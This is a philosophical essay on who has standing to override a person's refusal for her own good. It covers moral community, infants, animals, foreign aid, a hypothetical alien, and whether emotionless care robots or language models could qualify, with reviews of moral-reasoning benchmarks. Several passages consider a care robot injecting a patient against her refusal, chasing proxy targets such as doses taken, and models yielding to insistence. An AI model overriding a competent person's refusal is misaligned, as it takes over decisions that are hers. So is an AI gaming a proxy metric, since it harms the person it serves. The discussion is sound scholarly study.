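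But Strawson describes a demand for goodwill *or regard*, and Charlie can show Jane regard by believing her when she says she can manage. Taking part in a relationship therefore gives him a reason to hold back as well as a reason to help. Jane could resent his insistence as reasonably as his indifference. Even if Watson is right that reactive attitudes give reasons, those reasons may not favour intervention overall.

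### Who belongs

On one test, the members of a moral community are those who can hold one another accountable. Darwall thinks that addressing a moral demand to someone presupposes that she can recognise its authority and hold herself to it. R. Jay Wallace treats morality between people as a set of obligations they owe one another as equal members of the moral community, so a person who is wronged has a complaint of her own. Someone who behaves well but can't recognise another person's complaint as a reason to answer or to change would fail this test.

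Mason (2024), in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, offers a different test. A person is in the moral community, and open to ordinary blame, once she grasps morality well enough. When she goes wrong, we can tell her that she should have known better, because she could have reached a better answer from her own starting points if she had tried harder. Mason thinks that most people everywhere pass, including an otherwise wonderful aunt who is a bit homophobic, but that JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, does not. JoJo is the son of a brutal dictator and has grown up to share his father's values. He could join the community only with extensive education. Mason gives no exact threshold and accepts that there are borderline cases.

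The two tests can give different results. JoJo may resent disloyalty and feel ashamed of disappointing his father, so he has some practice in holding people to account, but he has a poor grasp of what people owe one another. A scholar of ethics who knew exactly what people owe one another, but dismissed every complaint against himself, might pass Mason's test and fail Darwall's.

Critics of Strawson have worried that his theory excuses people like JoJo too easily. According to *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), Watson argued that if blame is a way of addressing someone, Strawson's theory implies that extreme evil excuses itself, since an extremely evil person may be impossible to address in this way. Paternalism raises the opposite worry, that someone outside the moral community might lose a protection that members have. Suppose JoJo has diabetes, understands what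 insulin does and refuses it. His terrible values may give us reasons to restrain him for other people's sake, but they don't make it any easier to justify injecting him for his own sake. Even if Mason's test identifies whom to blame, we can't use it to decide whose refusal to respect.

### Three forms of the requirement

The claim that intervener and target must share a moral community could mean any of the following:

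- *Reasons:* only members have reason to intervene for the target's good. In a weaker form, members have a reason that outsiders lack.
- *Authority:* only members can have authority over the target, so an outsider's decision can never bind her.
- *Answerability:* nobody may intervene without being answerable to the target, who must be able to demand a justification and redress from someone capable of recognising the demand.

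These correspond to the three meanings of "standing", since answerability is a condition on permission. Someone could accept one and reject the others.

### Infants and adults with severe cognitive disabilities

A baby crawling towards a hot stove can't make or understand moral demands. If people had reason to help only fellow members of their moral community, nobody would have reason to pick her up. Anyone who wants to keep the reasons requirement must therefore apply it only to the intervener. Strawson's account allows this, because the demand for goodwill extends to everyone on whose behalf we can feel indignation. If a neighbour calmly watched the baby burn her hand, other people would be indignant on her behalf, even though she is too young to feel indignation herself.

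Babies also become members gradually. Strawson thinks that people raising children must combine the two attitudes in a compromise that keeps shifting in one direction, as "rehearsals" turn into real performances. When Ana was four, her mother may have explained the insulin to her and then injected her whatever she said. The explanation taught Ana to expect reasons from people who took charge of her, even though it gave her no veto.

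Some adults with severe cognitive disabilities will never make this transition. Long (2014), in *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents*, applies Strawson's ideas to criminal law and says that some mentally disabled people may never be proper objects of the reactive attitudes. But a person who cannot answer for her conduct may still be able to trust people, be hurt by them and show them what she wants. F, the woman in the House of Lords sterilisation case, was strongly attached to her mother.

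Carers also have an incentive to underestimate such people, since it is easier to manage someone than to find out what she is trying to say. Barnett's *International Paternalism* quotes the philosopher William Talbott, who describes the history of human rights as a rebellion against paternalistic excuses for oppression. One of Talbott's examples is the belief that people with disabilities needed custodians, when they actually needed others to remove the barriers to living independently.

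The authority requirement is consistent with these cases only because it barely applies to them. A decision can't bind a baby, because she doesn't know that anyone has made one. When we say that parents have authority over her, we mostly mean that other adults must leave certain decisions to the parents, and those adults are members of the moral community.

Answerability needs a larger change. Since the baby cannot call anyone to account, an intervener could answer to someone who speaks for her, and later to the child herself. A girl of fifteen may reasonably ask her parents why they agreed to an operation on her when she was two. If an adult will never be able to ask, someone else must always ask on their behalf, which is why Lord Goff wanted an independent person to represent a woman in F's position. The intervener would then need to share a moral community with the representative rather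 than with the target.

### Animals

Suppose Ana's dog, Bruno, also has diabetes. He struggles when he sees the needle, so Ana holds him still and injects him twice a day. Nobody may force this treatment on Ana, but few people would object to her forcing it on Bruno. Bruno wants to get away, but he has not considered his treatment and decided against it, so Ana does not take over a decision that was his to make. Her conduct may meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism but probably not Shiffrin's, because it is doubtful that a dog has legitimate control over its medical care.

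Bruno is more than an object for Ana to manage, though. Ho observes that dogs have emotions and that people can have reason to feel grateful to them for their loyalty. Rough handling might make Bruno afraid of Ana, and patience might win back his trust, but he can't ask her why she hurt him or forgive her once he knows.

Anyone who finds Bruno ill has a reason to help him, so the reasons requirement again fails if it applies to the target. Ana's right to decide about his treatment is a right against her neighbours, who may not inject him on their own initiative. She can never answer to Bruno himself, but she can answer to a vet, a neighbour who hears him howling, or a court that enforces the law against cruelty.

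This arrangement is less secure than answering to the animal would be. An owner may tell the vet that declawing her cat is for its safety, because it can't stay indoors if it keeps ruining the furniture. The cat can't reply that the operation was meant to protect the furniture. The more a target depends on others to speak for it, the more reason there is to check whose interests an intervention serves.

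### Foreign aid

People in other countries can usually speak for themselves, but those who intervene in their lives may not have to listen. Barnett (2015) argues in *Paternalism and Global Governance* that people are more uneasy about paternalism between countries than between individuals because community and equality are missing between countries.

His introduction to *International Paternalism* gives several examples. The United Nations refugee agency has manipulated food rations to get refugees to go home while it was still dangerous there, on the grounds that returning later would be more dangerous. Human rights activists often campaign for voting rights in places where many local groups care more about secure rights to their land. Western health organisations frequently run compulsory immunisation programmes and drug trials that violate rights patients have in Western countries. Some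 of these organisations may have had mixed motives, but we can test whether membership in a shared moral community matters separately from motive by considering only well-meant interventions, as Richardson (2016) does in *Only in the Ballpark of Paternalism*.

After an earthquake, a foreign doctor has as good a reason to treat the injured as a local one does. Therefore, if the relevant community is a country, the reasons requirement is false. If the community is all of humanity, the requirement may be true, but it excludes no human intervener and can't explain what is wrong with the ration policy.

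The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives the best-known argument for a narrower community. As Long explains, Duff thinks a criminal trial calls a person to account, which is possible "only within a normative community" to which both sides belong. For ordinary crimes, that community is the country. A rape in Poland is no less wrong than one in England, but Duff thinks it is not the business of English criminal law. *Responsibility, Authority, and the Bindingness of Norms* likewise bases the authority to hold people to a norm on membership in a "community of respect," whose members are jointly committed to its norms through their reactive attitudes towards one another.

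It is not obvious that authority to steer people works in the same way. If it does, refugees have no duty to go home just because a foreign agency has decided that they should. But a court accuses someone of a wrong, whereas refugees who stay in a camp need not have wronged anybody. The agency is trying to change where they live, not asking them to account for themselves. Membership also seems unnecessary for some kinds of authority. A Canadian who drives in France must obey the French police. Duff could say that she is a guest, but then people can have authority over someone who does not belong to their country.

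Long objects that Duff's theory is unstable even for criminal law. Duff refuses to base a country's criminal law on the moral community of humanity because he thinks this would not give local ties proper weight. Yet he bases international criminal law on humanity, which acts through international courts when someone commits a crime against humanity. If humanity has enough authority over those crimes, it is unclear why it has none over ordinary ones. Long suggests that local communities and humanity both matter to domestic and international criminal law. Different countries may reasonably disagree about which wrongs the public should punish, and international law should deal only with wrongs on which all reasonable countries agree.

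Long's suggestion can be adapted to aid. Outsiders have the strongest claim to intervene when nobody could reasonably object, as when they dig survivors out of rubble. They have a much weaker claim to decide that a village should have voting rights before land rights, since its people could reasonably prefer the opposite. Munch and Midtgaard similarly distinguished a stranger who stops someone from walking onto a collapsing bridge from one who hides a bottle opener. Compulsory immunisation is harder to classify because it also protects other people and so need not be entirely paternalistic.

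*The Triadic Relational Structure of Responsibility* defends Duff by appealing to self-government. Communities govern different spheres of life through their own norms and practices, and it matters that their members mostly decide these for themselves. If outsiders could call members to account, the members would lose some of this control. This defence doesn't depend on the outsiders being ignorant or unkind. Villagers would have a complaint against activists who chose their priorities for them, even if the activists chose well.

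Requiring intervener and target to share a moral community protects communities better than it protects the individuals in them. A woman whose village won't let her see a doctor gains little from the village's right to govern itself. The official in Ana's case belongs to the same country as she does, but that doesn't give him authority over her refusal. Shared membership is at most one of the requirements for authority over a competent adult.

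Duff also thinks that a state can lose its standing to call offenders to account if it allows severe social injustice. *Who's Still Standing?* (2006) accepts that the issue is important but argues that the analogy with individuals who lose standing is problematic. The analogy is also problematic for aid. A government that helped impoverish a country and now sends experts to manage its poor may look like Leo, who buys Priya cigarettes and then confiscates them. But Leo did both things himself, whereas a nurse the government sends may not have been born when it did the damage.

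The answerability requirement explains more of what is wrong in Barnett's cases. He compares forms of global paternalism by whether they use force or information, how widely they interfere, whether they aim to prevent harm or to emancipate people, whether the interveners' confidence rests on faith or evidence, and whom the interveners answer to. Today's aid uses much less force than the civilising missions of the colonial period, interferes less and relies more on evidence. Yet Barnett finds that aid organisations still rarely practise accountability to local people, though they call it a goal. He writes that after nearly every war in which outsiders come to build peace, local people can be heard wondering when they will be free of the rule of aid organisations.

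An organisation can be highly accountable and still fail the requirement. Duff, quoted in Gardner's *Relations of Responsibility* (2011), says that a claim that someone is responsible for something is incomplete until we specify to whom. The refugee agency may have to justify every dollar to its donors but never have to justify a cut in rations to the people who go hungry. It could put this right without recruiting staff from among the refugees, by explaining the policy to them, giving their elected representatives the power to stop it and letting the refugees take it to an independent tribunal.

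The unease Barnett observes doesn't prove that membership matters, since it may come from aid's poor record or from memories of empire. Each of his two explanations can also apply without the other. If Sweden secretly added vitamins to the milk it sold to Norway, Norwegians could object even though the two countries are equals. A poor woman can object to an official who tells her what to buy with her benefits, even though they are fellow citizens. In both cases, it would help if the people affected could find out what was being done to them and stop it.

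### A visitor of another kind

An invented case, not taken from any of these writers, separates membership in a moral community from nationality, ignorance and ill will. Iru is a visitor from another planet who has studied human medicine and ethics for two hundred years. Iru wishes people well and judges their interests more wisely than any doctor. But Iru's kind neither resent nor apologise, and Iru knows these practices only as an observer. Iru is leaving in the morning, and no human will be able to follow.

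On the way to Ana's house, Iru sees a toddler fall into a pond. Iru has a reason to pull the child out, and it would be strange to deny this just because Iru comes from somewhere else. The case is a counterexample to the strong form of the reasons requirement, even when that form applies only to interveners, but not to the weaker form. Iru may lack the particular reason Charlie had to show Jane concern, but saving the child's life is a sufficient reason to act.

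Iru may also save the child without being answerable to anyone afterwards. We don't expect human passers-by to make sure they can be held to account before they rescue a child from a pond. So answerability can't be a condition on every intervention. It becomes relevant when someone overrides a person who can decide for herself, or takes control of a person's life for longer than an emergency lasts.

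The authority requirement also fails to show that the intervener must be a member of the target's moral community. Suppose the earthquake has knocked out the traffic lights, and Iru stands at a junction directing cars. Raz could say that Iru has authority over the drivers, as a traffic legislator does, provided they can tell that Iru's signals are reliable. Neither Iru nor the nurse, who is a member, would have such authority over Ana's insulin.

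That night, Iru injects Ana while she sleeps. In the morning, Ana demands to know why, and Iru accurately describes her blood sugar. Ana replies that the decision was hers. Iru notes that Ana is upset and leaves. The decision would have been just as much Ana's if the nurse had injected her. But Ana could have reported the nurse, sued her, and accepted or refused her apology, whereas she has nobody to hold to account for what Iru did.

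Now suppose that Iru stays, accepts the hospital's rules, stops when a tribunal says so and treats Ana's complaint as a reason to act differently. Ana can still object to the injection, but she now has little objection to Iru that she wouldn't also have to the nurse, even though Iru is no more human than before and has no closer tie to her. Strawson might doubt that Iru could take her complaint to heart without feeling something like guilt, since he thinks we can't make moral demands on someone wholly without such feelings.

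### The best reply for membership

A defender of the membership requirement can reply that the second version of the story supports it. On Darwall's test, Iru joined the moral community by learning to treat Ana's complaints as reasons. Duff also holds that answerability is reciprocal, so anyone who calls another person to account must listen to the answer and be ready to answer in return. If so, Ana and an intervener who is answerable to her already have the kind of relationship that makes up a moral community. Answerability would not replace membership, because only a member could be answerable in this way.

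This reply also explains why membership should matter before anything has gone wrong. If the intervener makes a mistake, Ana will live with the consequences and may be the first to notice it. If the intervener can't recognise her complaint, she can only hope that its judgement is good, much as the East India Company's subjects had to. Even an intervener that never made mistakes would owe her some response for taking over her decision.

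The reply is persuasive for competent adults, but it makes membership rather different from what Duff had in mind. Anyone who can take part in mutual accountability may belong, whether or not they share a nationality, species or history. An intervener also needs more than the capacity to answer. There must be some arrangement, such as a tribunal or a continuing relationship, that gives the target a real chance to demand an answer. The staff of the refugee agency can all feel guilt and understand a complaint, but the refugees have no effective way to make one.

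For infants, some disabled adults and animals, an intervener can at most answer to somebody else on the target's behalf, and a brief rescue may not require even that. The requirement to share a moral community is strongest when the target is someone like Ana, who can speak for herself and has said no. The sister, the nurse, the stranger and the official could all meet it, but each would still need a reason to override Ana's refusal.

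## Whether moral competence without emotion is enough

Suppose the care robot in Ana's house answers to a tribunal, stops when told to and weighs her interests as well as any nurse. It has moral competence, meaning it can recognise morally relevant considerations and judge and act accordingly. But it feels nothing for Ana, and many people would say it still lacks something an intervener needs.

Emotion might help an intervener notice what Ana needs, supply concern for her, or make the intervention an act of care rather than just a useful service. Something other than emotion may be able to do one of these things but not another.

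### Noticing what a person needs

Care ethics is a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from dependence and close relationships rather than from rules between independent adults. Nel Noddings, one of its founders, held in *Caring* (1984) that a carer must be "engrossed" in the other person. The carer puts her own projects aside, takes in what the other is going through, and lets her energy go towards what the other is trying to do.

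Eva Feder Kittay gives an example in *Love's Labor* (1999). Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and does not speak. A new carer, Peggy, took Sesha to Central Park and struggled to get her through walking exercises that therapists had set. Peggy sat down exhausted and saw Sesha moving her head from side to side. She followed Sesha's gaze and realised that Sesha was watching a leaf fall. Peggy decided that from then on they would do things slowly and in Sesha's way.

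No checklist of Sesha's needs would have mentioned the leaf. Peggy noticed it when she had stopped pushing her own plan and was looking, and it's not obvious that she needed a particular emotion to do so. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that people pick up morally relevant facts in several ways, by seeing someone in pain, thinking a case through or being told, and that whether they get the information matters, not how they get it. A glucose monitor would detect a dangerous change in Ana's blood sugar before her sister did. Feelings can also mislead, as when a frightened sister treats every skipped meal as a crisis.

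Emotion is harder to replace when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Affection makes a flat tone of voice stand out from everything else that happened that day. A robot would need some other way to pick out what matters from everything its sensors record. Researchers can test whether a given robot can do this, and the robot's lack of feeling doesn't settle the question.

### Concern, and what is good for someone

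Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) defines a person's good as what one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. This makes her good distinct from what she values. Suppose Ana wants to give all her savings to protect a forest she will never see. A friend who cares about her might want her to keep some of the money for her old age, while agreeing that the forest is worth protecting.

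An unfeeling robot could still grasp Ana's good under this definition, which concerns what someone who cared about her *should* want for her. An agent can work that out without caring, just as a chess coach can tell a player which move to make if she wants a draw, whether or not the coach wants one. The robot would have to learn a great deal from people who do care, but it could still come to know what is good for Ana.

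Concern also moves people to act on what they know. Semler replies that an agent without feelings could still desire that others be well off, because philosophers commonly define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. The robot's aim of keeping Ana well might even be steadier than her sister's at four in the morning.

The danger is that the robot may pursue a proxy for Ana's good. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who tries to stop an algorithm from causing suffering by instructing it not to make people cry. Vaccinating a child makes the child cry, so the programmer adds an exception, and will need another for the next case nobody foresaw. Similarly, if the hospital scores Ana's robot on doses taken, the robot may press insulin on her on a day when insulin would harm her. Human carers chase targets too, but a nurse who cares about Ana has a reason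 to notice when the target no longer serves her good. Any substitute for concern would also have to make the robot notice such cases.

On Darwall's view, concern for Ana is no substitute for recognising her authority to refuse, so even perfect concern would not entitle anyone to override her. The sister's concern is admirable, but it does not give her a permission that a robot without concern would lack.

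### Making an act one of care

When Ana is ill in bed, her sister brings her soup, and the next day a robot brings the same soup. Ana may value her sister's visit less for the soup than because it shows that her sister cares how she is. The visit would mean less to Ana if she learned that someone had paid her sister to come.

The helper need not feel anything at that moment. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel only tired, and a son may visit a difficult father out of duty, but their acts can still express a commitment because each has given up something for the other person. A robot without feelings gives up nothing it would have enjoyed. Ana's sister could express her own care by sending the robot with the soup, as she might by sending flowers.

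In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that engineers have built artificial agents that respond to moral reasons but have no conscious experience. She argues that we sometimes have reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker to one of these agents, even if humans judge no better. Humans feel emotions and have moral status, and she thinks these differences matter in cases involving relationships and some forms of responsibility.

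They probably don't help anyone who wants to override a refusal. Noddings thinks that caring is incomplete until the other person receives it, and Kittay holds that an act succeeds as care only if the person cared for can take it up as care. On these views, the sister's warmth can't turn an unwanted injection into successful care. Emotion adds much more meaning to help that Ana welcomes, or might come to welcome, than to help she has rejected.

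### Psychopathy

Philosophers have looked for evidence about morality without emotion in people with unusual emotional lives, such as psychopaths. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits, including callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse, that people have to different degrees. Véliz points out that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments fluently, but she concludes that their lack of moral emotion leaves them unable to appreciate morality.

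Studies of psychopaths' moral understanding have had mixed results. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others. He described moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, and asked whether each would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. Most people say that only the moral wrongs would still be wrong. The psychopathic offenders hardly distinguished the two, because they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs too, perhaps to make a good impression. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in a 2012 study of 109 offenders by telling them how many of the acts were moral wrongs. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

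Sorting acts correctly shows only a limited understanding of morality, since a person can know what others count as wrong just as he knows the rules of etiquette. But the results don't establish that psychopaths lack moral understanding because they lack feeling. Semler suggests that they may understand morality but not be motivated by it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than not moral agents at all. They also have wider problems with governing their own conduct, and these, rather than a lack of feeling, could explain their failures.

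A psychopathic nurse might read Ana's fear accurately and exploit it. He is dangerous because he wants things for himself and her distress doesn't restrain him. An unfeeling robot need not want anything for itself, although its designers may have given it an aim that conflicts with Ana's good. The comparison with psychopathy is therefore a reason to examine a robot's aims closely, but it doesn't show that every agent without emotion would behave like the nurse.

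### Autism

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett reached a different conclusion from another human case. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), she accepted the clinical view of the time that autistic people have difficulty with empathy, but pointed out that many have a strong conscience. They want to act rightly, and may work out by explicit reasoning what someone else feels or what a situation requires. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, an idea she took from Kant, rather than on empathy. She thought psychopaths lack this concern, since they often disregard reasons to do with their own future as well as other people's interests.

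Her argument does not imply that autistic people don't care about others, since someone can have trouble telling what another person feels and still care. Elisa Aaltola, whose work Semler discusses, distinguishes cognitive empathy (representing another person's state of mind) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Aaltola draws on research suggesting that autistic people have high affective and low cognitive empathy, and that psychopaths have the reverse, to argue that moral agency requires affective empathy. If she is right about the research, Kennett's own example counts against the idea that reason without feeling is enough for moral agency.

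This contrast between the two groups is too simple. Autistic people differ greatly from one another. Some have emotional difficulties, which some researchers attribute to alexithymia, or trouble identifying one's own feelings. Many autistic people do not have alexithymia. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has also argued that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too.

The case of autism supports the claim that someone can notice what others need without easily reading their faces. A nurse who has trouble reading faces, and so asks Ana whether she is frightened, may learn more than a colleague who trusts his impression. But autistic people who work out what others need by reasoning do not lack concern for them. Semler accepts that no known being both entirely lacks affective empathy and counts as a moral agent, so human cases can't show whether such an agent is possible.

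### Judging an agent by its conduct

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define moral agency without asking what goes on inside an agent. An agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, and a good one if its observable conduct stays within a moral threshold. They imagine watching a hospital through a security camera as one agent cures a patient and another kills one. We would evaluate both acts before learning that one agent was human and the other was software.

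Floridi and Sanders hold a behaviourist conception of moral agency and call the result "mind-less morality." As Véliz explains, they call an agent accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. They do not claim that software deserves blame. Véliz objects that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as open to praise and blame.

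The behaviourist conception can't establish standing, whoever is right about the word "agent." Two burglars may both be sources of good because each makes Ana healthier, but the one who finds her unconscious has an excuse and the one who injects her against her will does not. An agent can also be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense without being able to hear a complaint.

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a test suited to this conception. In a moral Turing test, a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. They saw that a machine might fail by being too good, so they also proposed asking the judge which of the two behaves less morally.

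In 2024, Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the moral Turing test. They showed 299 American adults pairs of written moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Before participants knew that a computer was involved, they rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Once they knew, they could identify the computer's work more often than chance, possibly because it was better. The experiment measured how good the evaluations seemed to readers, so an articulate psychopath might also have done well. It could not show whether GPT-4 had weighed anything in reaching its evaluations.

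### Sentience and the right reasons

Véliz argues that moral agents must be sentient, meaning able at least to feel pleasure and pain, so good conduct is not enough. She imagines a "moral zombie" that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. A woman asks it to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has no idea what pain is like. In her view, a reason must matter to the agent who acts on it, and nothing matters to a being that can't feel. She thinks an agent must have felt some pleasure and pain, but need not have had the same experiences as the person it responds to, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

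Semler answers that the zombie could know everything about pain except how it feels. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. That seems enough for the zombie to know what it ought to do. People have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, yet they can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz can reply that these people have at least suffered themselves. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, but asks why a small amount of felt experience should make such a difference when people already have to reason so far beyond their own experience.

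Neither has a decisive argument. The woman with the sore foot mainly needs the zombie to get off her foot and stay off. Its reasons matter to her in new situations, because a machine that has only learned to move when someone says "ouch" may stand on the foot of a person who can't speak.

Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only program it. She has in mind software such as the systems that find vulnerable people and advertise expensive, low-quality colleges to them. Today's language models often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. But they also give way to users who merely insist, so a changed answer doesn't prove that a model has responded to a reason.

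In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons that also apply to care robots. They argued that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules can't reproduce moral judgement. They added that even a machine that chose the same targets as a good soldier would not choose them for the right reasons. They compared such a machine to a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates but kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would object to sending him even though his conduct is correct. They regarded this as a pro tanto objection, which much better results could outweigh.

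The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that the argument about rules relies on an outdated picture of AI. A modern chess program learns from experience to take account of things like the safety of its king, rather than following a rule for every position, and a robot might learn to take account of moral considerations in the same way. The essay also describes a "machine guilt" that would represent a wrong act and its seriousness, and would make the robot revise its future choices, though the robot would feel no pain.

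This answers the argument about rules well but the argument about reasons less well, because a program can be sensitive to a consideration without acting for its sake. Semler's more direct answer is that an agent acts for a moral reason, whether or not it feels anything, if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and helps for that reason. The comparison with the racist is also unfair, since he has a bad motive and the machine may have none. A patient can reasonably accept an operation from a surgeon who is interested only in the technical problem. But someone who overrides Ana has to explain why. If a machine has no reasons of its own, "for your own good" would be untrue of it, and the paternalists are the people who set its aims.

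These arguments usually assume that machines feel nothing, which is disputed for current systems. Véliz thinks that feeling may require a biological body and that anyone who claims otherwise must prove it. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against several scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Other researchers think there is already enough uncertainty to justify precautions. A model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence either way, because it has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings and developers influence how it talks about itself. Even if a model had feelings, they might not include concern for Ana.

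### What tests of language models measure

Researchers can test how well language models handle moral questions without settling what the models feel. Julia Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that most such tests cover only moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers. They define moral competence as producing those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. UAB, the American university where one of Haas's co-authors works, cites organ transplant allocation as a decision that would require evidence of competence first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an even more demanding definition, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern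 for others, and concludes that current models do not meet it.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations published from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested the model's verdicts. Only 48 per cent asked for a justification, 33 per cent tested whether the model could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and 4 per cent tested whether it could tell when it needed more information. Nearly all used scenarios in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts.

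That convenience seems to make the models look more competent than they are. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard vignettes. When the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did worse than the humans. Peggy had no vignette in the park and had to discover for herself that the leaf mattered.

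Chiu et al. (2026), in *MoReBench*, tried to score models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should include, and an automated judge checked the models' analyses against it. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the weighted criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think those scores are misleadingly low. They had models write their own checklists, as the philosophers had done. In a sample of 100 cases, the checklists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. They also used two models to find and rewrite criteria that were too specific, which changed 44 per cent of all the criteria. The average score for the original analyses then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

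The reanalysis makes it hard to argue that models overlook most of what matters in a written dilemma, but it is weaker evidence that they reason well. The small model LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' points in its checklists, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it scored only 53.5 when it had to analyse the cases. Listing considerations is evidently easier than combining them. After the rewriting, even very small models scored close to 90, so the criteria may have become too lenient to distinguish good reasoning from ordinary reasoning. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

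In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices showed the consistent ranking that weighing would produce. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than cruelty, no ranking of those wrongs could have produced its choices. The researchers gave five models pairs of wrongs to compare, at six levels of severity and in two orders, for 60 sets of choices. In 60 per cent of the sets, a single ranking fitted the option that the model favoured in every pair. That share fell to 13 per cent when the model also had to favour each of those options with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

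Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Such averages can make a model look more principled than it is in individual decisions like those Ana would be subject to. However, the researchers recorded the answers before any step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning might have made the answers more consistent. The order of options also affects people's moral choices.

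Models' explanations are not a reliable guide to their choices either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all explanations from 13 models used the language of the highest stages in a well-known theory of moral development, regardless of the model's size or the prompt. In some models, the explanation did not match the chosen action. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that several models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that most of those models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A robot with that tendency might leave Ana alone if someone asked "Should I inject her?" and inject her if someone asked "Should I leave her alone?"

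Most of these studies measure whether models give good answers, and MoReBench measures how well they state good reasons. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gets a little closer to testing whether a model's reasons affect its judgments, by checking that it picks out the same moral features when only irrelevant details change. None of the studies can show that a model would respect a refusal. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, models added 397 points about duties, rights or autonomy that the philosophers had missed, while the philosophers added 237 that the models had missed. But a checklist treats autonomy as one item among many, each with its own weight. A model could mention Ana's right to refuse every time, earn full marks for it and still weigh her refusal against her blood sugar, which is the mistake Groll's doctor made with Bob.

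## The case against equal standing for robots, and the replies

Suppose a care robot made every decision about Ana exactly as well as her nurse. The philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho argues that the robot would still have less reason than the nurse to override Ana for her own good. In his view, people have a reason to intervene that an emotionless robot lacks, so the same act may sometimes be permissible for a person and impermissible for a robot. He doesn't claim that robots may never intervene.

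### The equivalence thesis

Ho starts from the behaviourist conception of moral agency, according to which only an agent's conduct matters. He doesn't endorse it, but he thinks it tempts people to accept what he calls the equivalence thesis, that humans and robots in the same circumstances have the same moral reasons. If a robot counts as a moral agent because it acts as well as a good person, whatever justifies the person's act would seem to justify the robot's too. Some writers expect robots to surpass us morally and become our mentors, much as Go players now study AlphaGo, a program that beat the best of them. Such robots might also become our guardians and stop us from harming ourselves.

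Ho's argument is about robots that act morally in everyday life without human supervision. He stipulates that they are not persons and have no emotions, consciousness or sense of self. His model is the ordinary robots in the film *I, Robot* (2004). His argument would not apply to robots that were persons. He thinks building such robots would be unwise, because they would have human rights and we could not use them merely to serve our needs.

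Dworkin's three conditions may not apply to robots without beliefs or motives. Ho instead uses Dworkin's shorter definition, which covers interference "defended or motivated by a claim" that the target will be better off. Under this definition, someone other than the robot can supply the defence. Similarly, Ho distinguishes motivating reasons, which move an agent, from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an act whether or not the agent thinks of them. A robot that watches a girl drown when it could save her has failed to do what the normative reasons require, even if it can't understand them.

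Two agents can both be free to act but have reasons of different strength. A father and a stranger who can both swim may each rescue the father's drowning daughter, but we could criticise the father for waiting to see whether the stranger would jump in first. In another of Ho's examples, James is seven and dangerously overweight. His health gives both his mother, Mary, and his doctor, David, a reason to make him lose weight, and his autonomy gives them a reason not to. Being his mother gives Mary a further reason, which might permit her to force him to lose weight when David may not.

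Mary's reason is compatible with the equivalence thesis because it depends on a particular relationship, not on being human. Ho needs a reason that people in general have and his robots lack. He draws this human-relative reason from Watson's reading of Strawson and illustrates it with Charlie, who walked away when Jane fell on the stairs. Jane's pain would give a passing robot a reason to help. But the robot would lack Charlie's additional reason, because it has no reactive attitudes and so does not take part by default in relationships in which people expect goodwill from one another.

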